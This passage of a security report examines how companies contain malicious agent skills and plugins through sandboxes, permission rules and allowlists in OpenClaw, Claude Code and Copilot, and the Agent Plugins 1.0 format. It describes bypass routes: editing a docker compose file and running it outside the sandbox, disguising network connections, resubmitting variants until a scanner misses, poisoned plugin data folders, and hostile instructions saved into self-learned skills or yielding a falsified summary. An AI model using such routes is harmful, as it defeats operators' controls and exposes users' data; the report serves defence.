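That advantage shrinks when the boundary has to include a site such as GitHub, where a hostile skill could also upload stolen files. Anthropic also warns that its sandbox checks the address a program claims to contact but doesn't read the encrypted traffic, so a program can sometimes disguise a connection to another site. Containment also does little to prevent harm that uses only permitted actions, such as the falsified summary. Scanners and human reviewers can still help find the instructions behind such harm, so it is best to limit a skill's access first and then look for misuse of the access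 it keeps.

### Skills that need dangerous permissions

Some skills can't work under tight access limits. A deployment skill has to change live servers, and a backup skill has to read nearly everything. Other tools fail inside Claude Code's sandbox for technical reasons. Docker, which runs programs in containers, doesn't work there, and on a Mac the command-line tools for GitHub and Google Cloud may fail too. Anthropic suggests running these tools outside the sandbox, where they have the user's full access and stored credentials.

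Such exceptions can be broader than they look. If a user exempts `docker compose`, Claude can still edit the file that tells `docker compose` what to run, then run the command outside the sandbox. A hostile skill could use the same two steps. Exempting one Docker command is safer than exempting all of them, but it doesn't prevent this attack.

For these skills, the user can turn off autonomous invocation, as Anthropic recommends for deployment, and add a rule that requires the user's approval before the dangerous command runs. A credential with narrow rights gives stronger protection. If the deployment key works only on a test server, the live server will reject it, even when a hostile skill fully controls the agent.

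## Allowlists in agent products and what they cost

Permission limits reduce the damage a hostile skill can do once an agent follows it. A strict allowlist should keep that skill away from the agent, because it blocks every unapproved skill. OpenClaw, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot all have settings of this kind, but they check different things and leave different gaps.

### The case for refusing unknown skills

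ClawHub's scanners have to check everything that anyone publishes, while a company can have a person read each skill its own staff use, since there might be only 50. That person also has access to information unavailable to a registry. For example, if a skill uploads files to a backup server, as one in *Skill-Inject* did, someone inside the company can find out who runs the server.

Attackers can also keep publishing versions of a malicious skill until a scanner misses one. Suppose a scanner misses a share m of malicious skills and an attacker publishes n versions. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one version gets through is 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ. With a 13% miss rate and 20 versions, the chance is about 94%. Real misses aren't independent, since a scanner that catches one version will usually catch its near copies. But an attacker can often test versions privately against the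 same scanner and publish only the one that passes.

Under an allowlist, a skill that passes the scanner still needs somebody at the company to want it and somebody to approve it. Publishing 300 more copies does little to make either happen. The list also serves as an inventory. When Zenity Labs reported the cloned Paperclip skills, a company with an allowlist could have checked within minutes whether it had approved one.

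OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a draft guide from a non-profit known for its rankings of software security risks, recommends that companies keep an allowlist or an internal copy of approved skills. The case for this depends on users not being able to easily install unlisted skills, and on each entry identifying exactly what someone reviewed. Current products only partly meet these conditions.

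### What the products check

| Setting | What it matches | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's `allowBundled` | Names of skills shipped with OpenClaw | Every skill from anywhere else |
| OpenClaw's skill list for an agent | Skill names | A different skill with an approved name |
| OpenClaw's install policy | Whatever the operator's own program checks, including the files | Skills that reach a skill folder without an installation |
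| Claude Code's `strictKnownMarketplaces` | The source of a plugin catalogue | Skills outside plugins, and anything an approved catalogue lists |
| Copilot's `strictKnownMarketplaces` | The marketplace a plugin comes from | Probably developers who use a personal licence |
| A private plugin repository | A signed, fixed version | Any other source the agent still accepts |

OpenClaw's *Skills config* limits `allowBundled` to bundled skills, though the setting is easy to misread as a general allowlist. Listing one approved skill there turns off the others that came with OpenClaw, but skills from ClawHub still load.

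OpenClaw's lists for individual agents are broader. An agent with no list can use any skill, while an agent with an empty list gets none. The lists identify skills only by name. According to the June 2026 edition of OpenClaw's *Skills config*, skills in the agent's workspace folder take priority over installed ones, so a different skill in that folder could presumably replace an approved one by using the same name.

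The install policy can be much stricter, although it is off by default. OpenClaw gives the operator's program the skill's name, source, version and the location of the downloaded files, so the program can hash the files and check the result against a list. If the hash isn't on the list, the program should return "block" rather than "warn", because a user at the terminal can override a warning by typing the skill's name. OpenClaw doesn't run the policy at a normal startup, so the policy would probably miss a folder that someone copied in by hand.

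The program should check the source as well as the name, because the same name can lead to different code. For plugins, OpenClaw normally treats a plain name as an npm package unless it belongs to an official plugin. A plugin from ClawHub needs a prefix.

In Claude Code, administrators can list the allowed marketplaces in `strictKnownMarketplaces`, a managed setting that users can't override. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks the list when a user adds a marketplace and again at each installation and update, so it also covers marketplaces added before the list was set. Leaving the setting out allows every marketplace, while an empty list allows none.

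Administrators can write narrow or broad entries in the allowlist. Atlan's *Managed installation*, a deployment guide from a data-management company, tells administrators to write the source identically in this list and in the setting that supplies the marketplace, including any version reference. *Plugin Marketplace Hosting & Distribution*, a copy of the Claude Code documentation, describes a pattern that allows every marketplace on an internal server. Under that pattern, any employee who can create a repository on the server may be able to create an approved marketplace.

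A company can also approve a marketplace whose plugins nobody has approved. Anthropic's *Plugin marketplaces* explains that an entry can refer to files inside the marketplace, another Git repository, a zip file, an npm package or a folder produced by running a command on the user's machine. A company that allowlists a public marketplace therefore accepts whatever its maintainer adds later. A private marketplace that contains the plugins' files is safer, because the company controls both the catalogue and the code.

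The marketplace list doesn't cover skills in a user's personal folder or in a project. Administrators can block those with `strictPluginOnlyCustomization`, but that also blocks harmless skills that employees wrote for themselves. Anthropic also describes ways to load a plugin without a marketplace, for example from a local folder named on the command line. A company that wants a strict allowlist should test whether its settings prevent this.

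In June, GitHub (2026) released a public preview of a setting with the same name for VS Code and Copilot's command-line tool. Copilot applies it automatically to people whose licence comes from the company. Small organisations may prefer the simpler option in Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, where owners can choose which of their organisation's plugins members may see and use.

Other companies sell private repositories. *Stop Treating Coding Agent Plugins Like Settings*, from the software company JFrog, describes one that stores signed plugin versions nobody can alter, limits who may download them, and records which machines did. Claude Code can use the repository as its marketplace. For Cursor and Codex, JFrog's command-line tool checks the approved plugins and copies them into the right folders. This makes approved plugins easy to get, but a developer who can write to those folders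 can presumably add unapproved plugins. JFrog listed security scanning as "coming soon", so customers still needed another way to decide what to approve.

### Agent Plugins 1.0

On 6 August 2026, GitHub, AWS, Anysphere (which makes Cursor), Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel published a common package format for plugins, and Google joined as a core maintainer (GitHub, *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app*, 2026). The format would have been a natural place for signatures and permissions. A plugin in this format is a folder with a manifest called `plugin.json`. It can contain skills and MCP servers, which are programs that connect an agent to outside tools and data.

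The specification from Agent Plugins, the project behind the format, allows ten fields in the manifest. They include the name, version, author and repository, but none is for a signature, a hash, permissions or network addresses. An author can't usefully add one, because products must ignore any field they don't recognise. Vendors can define their own fields in a section called `extensions`, but other vendors' products skip these, so a permission list that one vendor defined for its own agent would do nothing in another's.

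Products must reject package files whose paths lead outside the plugin's folder. But Agent Plugins notes that these rules "do not sandbox a plugin subprocess", so a program in the plugin can still open the user's other files.

The specification also doesn't define how to hash a folder, so two products that approve plugins by hash could compute different hashes for identical files unless both use Git's method. One of its examples starts an MCP server with `npx`, and a hash of the plugin wouldn't cover any code that `npx` downloads.

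Each plugin with a local MCP server gets a data folder that survives updates, and Agent Plugins suggests storing installed dependencies there. A malicious version 1 could leave an altered library in that folder, and a clean version 2 with the correct hash might then run it. A company that replaces a malicious plugin should delete the data folder too.

The group left these matters out deliberately. Vercel's *Introducing Agent Plugins* assigns installation, distribution and policy to each product, and the Agentic AI Foundation adds permissions to that list. A small format was probably easier for competitors to agree on, and a company can still keep hashes and permissions in its own records. But plugins now move between products more easily than the controls on them do. Vaughan (2026), in *Agent Plugins 1.0*, counts six products that one compromised plugin could reach. Crosley, in a separate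 article also titled *Agent Plugins 1.0*, advises companies to budget for a different allowlist in each product.

### A complete entry

An entry for the `meeting-notes` skill could look like this. The publisher, hash and reviewer are invented.

```
skill:         meeting-notes
publisher:     Northfield Tools, git.northfield.example/skills
version:       1.4.2
hash:          sha256:9f3c...e1 (every file in the folder)
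dependencies:  Python 3.13 standard library only
tools:         read transcripts/, run scripts/clean.py, write minutes/
network:       none
invocation:    the model may choose it
reviewer:      D. Marsh, 5 October 2026
expires:       5 April 2027
```

None of the products above has a single setting for all of this, so a company would have to split the entry across several settings and keep some of it in its own records.

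| Field | What it prevents | What can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | An imitation that uses the same name | A marketplace list or an install policy |
| Version | An update that nobody has reviewed | A fixed version in the company's catalogue |
| Hash | Changed files under an approved version number | A pinned commit, if the agent checks it, or an install policy |
| Dependencies | Outside code that the reviewer never saw | Copies in the package, or exact versions with hashes |
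| Tools | Actions that the task doesn't need | Permission rules, usually for the whole agent |
| Network | Stolen data going out, and new code or instructions coming in | A sandbox's list of addresses, usually for the whole agent |
| Invocation | The model opening a risky skill that nobody asked for | The product's setting for that skill |
| Reviewer | Approvals that nobody can explain later | The company's records |
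| Expiry date | An old approval that stays valid after circumstances change | A script that removes expired entries |

The hash matters more than the version number, because a publisher can put the same number on different files. The version is still useful to people, who can't tell from a hash whether they have the latest release. The company should compute the hash itself from the files the reviewer read. If it copies the hash from the publisher's website, an attacker who controls both the files and the website can replace the files and post a hash that matches them.

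The invocation field depends on the tools and network fields. If a later version of `meeting-notes` could also email the minutes to participants, the reviewer should probably require a command from the user.

An expiry date is useful even if the skill's files never change. The company may start storing personnel files in `transcripts/`, for example, or researchers may discover a new way to hide instructions. Six months is an arbitrary choice. A skill that handles payments might need a monthly review, and a text-only style guide could go a year between reviews.

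OWASP proposes a similar record, the Universal Skill Format, which the skill's author would write and include in the package. It has fields for file paths, network addresses, a signing key and a hash, but none for the invocation mode, the company's reviewer or an expiry date. The author's declaration is a good starting point for a review because the reviewer can check its specific claims against the skill's behavior.

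The risk level in a skill's file shouldn't replace the company's review. OWASP suggests that this field would let companies apply policies automatically, without reviewing each skill, but it also warns in the same guide that an attacker can label a destructive skill as safe. The format's "scan status" has the same weakness if the skill's author fills it in. The company should assign the risk level itself and run its own scan.

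### Allowlists for ordinary software

Companies already use allowlists for ordinary programs. In 2015, the US standards agency NIST published a guide to them, SP 800-167, which uses the older term "application whitelisting". It describes lists that identify programs by file path, name, size, publisher's signature or hash, and treats a path or name alone as weak evidence of what a file is. Hashes are more reliable, but somebody has to update the list every time a program is patched. NIST advises organisations to start in a monitoring mode, which only records what the list would have blocked. A company could introduce a skill allowlist the same way to find out which skills its staff depend on.

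Some package managers have a narrower allowlist that covers only install scripts. Since version 10 (January 2025), the JavaScript package manager pnpm has run a dependency's install scripts only if the project lists that package. This stops malware that runs during installation, but not malicious code in the package's main files, which runs when the developer's program uses them. Some legitimate packages also don't work until a developer lists them. For skills, the equivalent rule would block declared installers but not instructions that the agent follows later.

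### Review work and delay

Review work grows with the number of skills and updates. Suppose a company uses 50 skills and spends two hours reviewing each one at first. If each skill then gets four updates a year, and each update takes half an hour to review, that comes to 200 hours in the first year and 100 hours a year afterwards. The company could reduce this by dropping skills that few people use and by reading only the changes in each update.

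Whether the reviews are worth the money depends on how often a malicious skill would otherwise get in. *"Do Not Mention This to the User"*, a USENIX Security 2026 study by Liu and colleagues that OWASP cites, confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. If the company picked its 50 skills at random from such a collection, it would have about an 8% chance of getting at least one malicious skill. At $100 an hour, the first year of reviews would cost $20,000. Even if they caught every malicious skill, the reviews would pay for themselves only if one such skill would cause a loss of more than about $260,000.

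The real break-even point could be much lower. The 157 are only the confirmed cases, attackers imitate the kinds of skill people look for, and the calculation leaves out harmless skills that become malicious after an update. Still, the calculation helps explain why a review that makes sense for a bank may not make sense for a hobbyist. A small firm could rely on a marketplace that somebody else reviews, as long as it knows what the reviewer checks.

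An allowlist can also delay security fixes, because the old version stays in use until someone approves the new one. OWASP calls this "patch lag". As an example, it cites the security company SecurityScorecard, which counted 12,812 copies of OpenClaw that attackers could take over remotely. Those were copies of the agent, not skills, and OWASP doesn't connect them with any allowlist. People evidently leave fixes uninstalled for other reasons too.

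A company can review security fixes before other updates, but it shouldn't skip the review. OWASP warns that an attacker who has taken over a skill can publish a malicious "v1.0.1" that looks like a patch. If the flaw is serious and nobody has time to read the fix, the company can suspend the skill until someone has read it.

### Installing around the list

If approval takes three weeks, some people will bypass it. JFrog describes developers who copy agent commands from Slack messages and install from personal copies of repositories. OWASP cites a Bitdefender report of employees who installed OpenClaw on company devices with a single command and no security review. JFrog and Bitdefender sell products for this problem, but the behavior is familiar from other software.

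Technical controls only partly prevent users from getting around an allowlist. A user can switch to an agent that the company doesn't manage, or paste a skill's text into the conversation. No control on installation would detect the pasted text, and the agent could follow it with all its usual permissions. A strict list could make the company less safe if it led people to copy instructions from a chat instead of installing skills from a registry that scans them.

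The best remedy is to make approval quick. A company could promise an answer within two days and publish the reasons for refusals. It could also provide a trial agent that runs unapproved skills in a sandbox with no passwords, customer data or access to internal systems. People could then test whether a skill is useful before anyone spends time on a full review. The ordinary agent still needs limits on its permissions, because they also apply to text that someone pastes in.

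### Who controls the list

Whoever controls an allowlist decides whose skills people can use. This matters little when a company makes a list for its own staff, because the author of a rejected skill can still offer it elsewhere. It would matter far more if the companies behind the most popular agents accepted only skills from their own marketplaces. They could exclude a competitor or charge for approval, and a volunteer with a good skill for a rare task might never get it reviewed.

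A platform can restrict choice without refusing any particular skill. JFrog complains that Cursor's team marketplace accepts only plugins hosted on GitHub, which prevents customers from connecting it directly to JFrog's repository. JFrog has an obvious interest in changing this, but companies that keep their code outside GitHub have the same problem.

The allowlist is also a target for attackers. Anthropic lets administrators require a marketplace on every machine, so an attacker who took over that marketplace could reach the whole company through a channel its staff trust. The company should therefore require at least two people to approve each change. OWASP recommends a similar rule for emergency updates to registries. To limit favouritism, the company can publish its criteria and let staff appeal to someone other than the original reviewer.

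### Skills that agents write

An allowlist based on publishers and versions doesn't fit skills that an agent writes for itself. In June 2026, OpenClaw's agents did not propose such skills on their own by default, and the operator had to approve an agent's request to apply one. Now, by default, a background process reviews the agent's work after a substantial task, and the agent can save or update skills without approval. OpenClaw announces the changes in the conversation, lets the user undo them, and archives learned skills that go unused for 30 days.

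An agent that saves its own skills can work out how to file an expense report in a badly designed system once, then reuse the method next month. The skill also doesn't come from a stranger. But the agent may have read a stranger's web page or email during the task, and if it copied a hostile instruction from there into the skill, that instruction could affect later sessions. The user can undo a change only after noticing something wrong with it.

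The install policy probably doesn't apply to these skills, because OpenClaw doesn't list them among the installations the policy covers. A company with a strict allowlist can set the feature's mode to `off`, which stops the background learning but still lets users ask the agent to create a skill. It could then treat each new skill as a draft and have someone read it and record its hash before other agents use it. This is slower, and employees will lose some of the convenience that made them want the feature. Automatic learning is easier to accept in an agent that has no access to sensitive data or payments.

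### False confidence

People may take "approved" to mean "safe". An employee might stop checking what an approved skill produces, or an administrator might give it access that the reviewer never considered. If AIR's `brand-landingpage` had passed a company's review, staff could have been less suspicious when the outside page changed. Each allowlist entry should state what the approval covers, and the company needs a quick way to withdraw approval.

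OWASP says that "No single control is sufficient" and recommends combining signatures, records of where a skill came from, least privilege, sandboxes, scanning and oversight by the organisation. Each has a different weakness. For example, a signature would have shown that `brand-landingpage` came from AIR, but not that AIR intended to replace the page. In this combination, the allowlist is where a company records the results of its other checks.

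OWASP's advice is sensible, but the guide is still at version 0.5 and some of its evidence is unreliable. It attributes the vulnerability rates from *Agent Skills in the Wild* to Nvidia's SkillSpector project, although that study used a different detector. It also presents Snyk's 13.4% figure as the share that pattern matching missed, when it is actually the share of skills with a critical problem.

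Neither OWASP nor the vendors compare incident counts at companies with and without an allowlist. The case for a strict list therefore depends on reasoning from known attacks, and nobody has yet measured how much of the benefit remains when employees work around the list.
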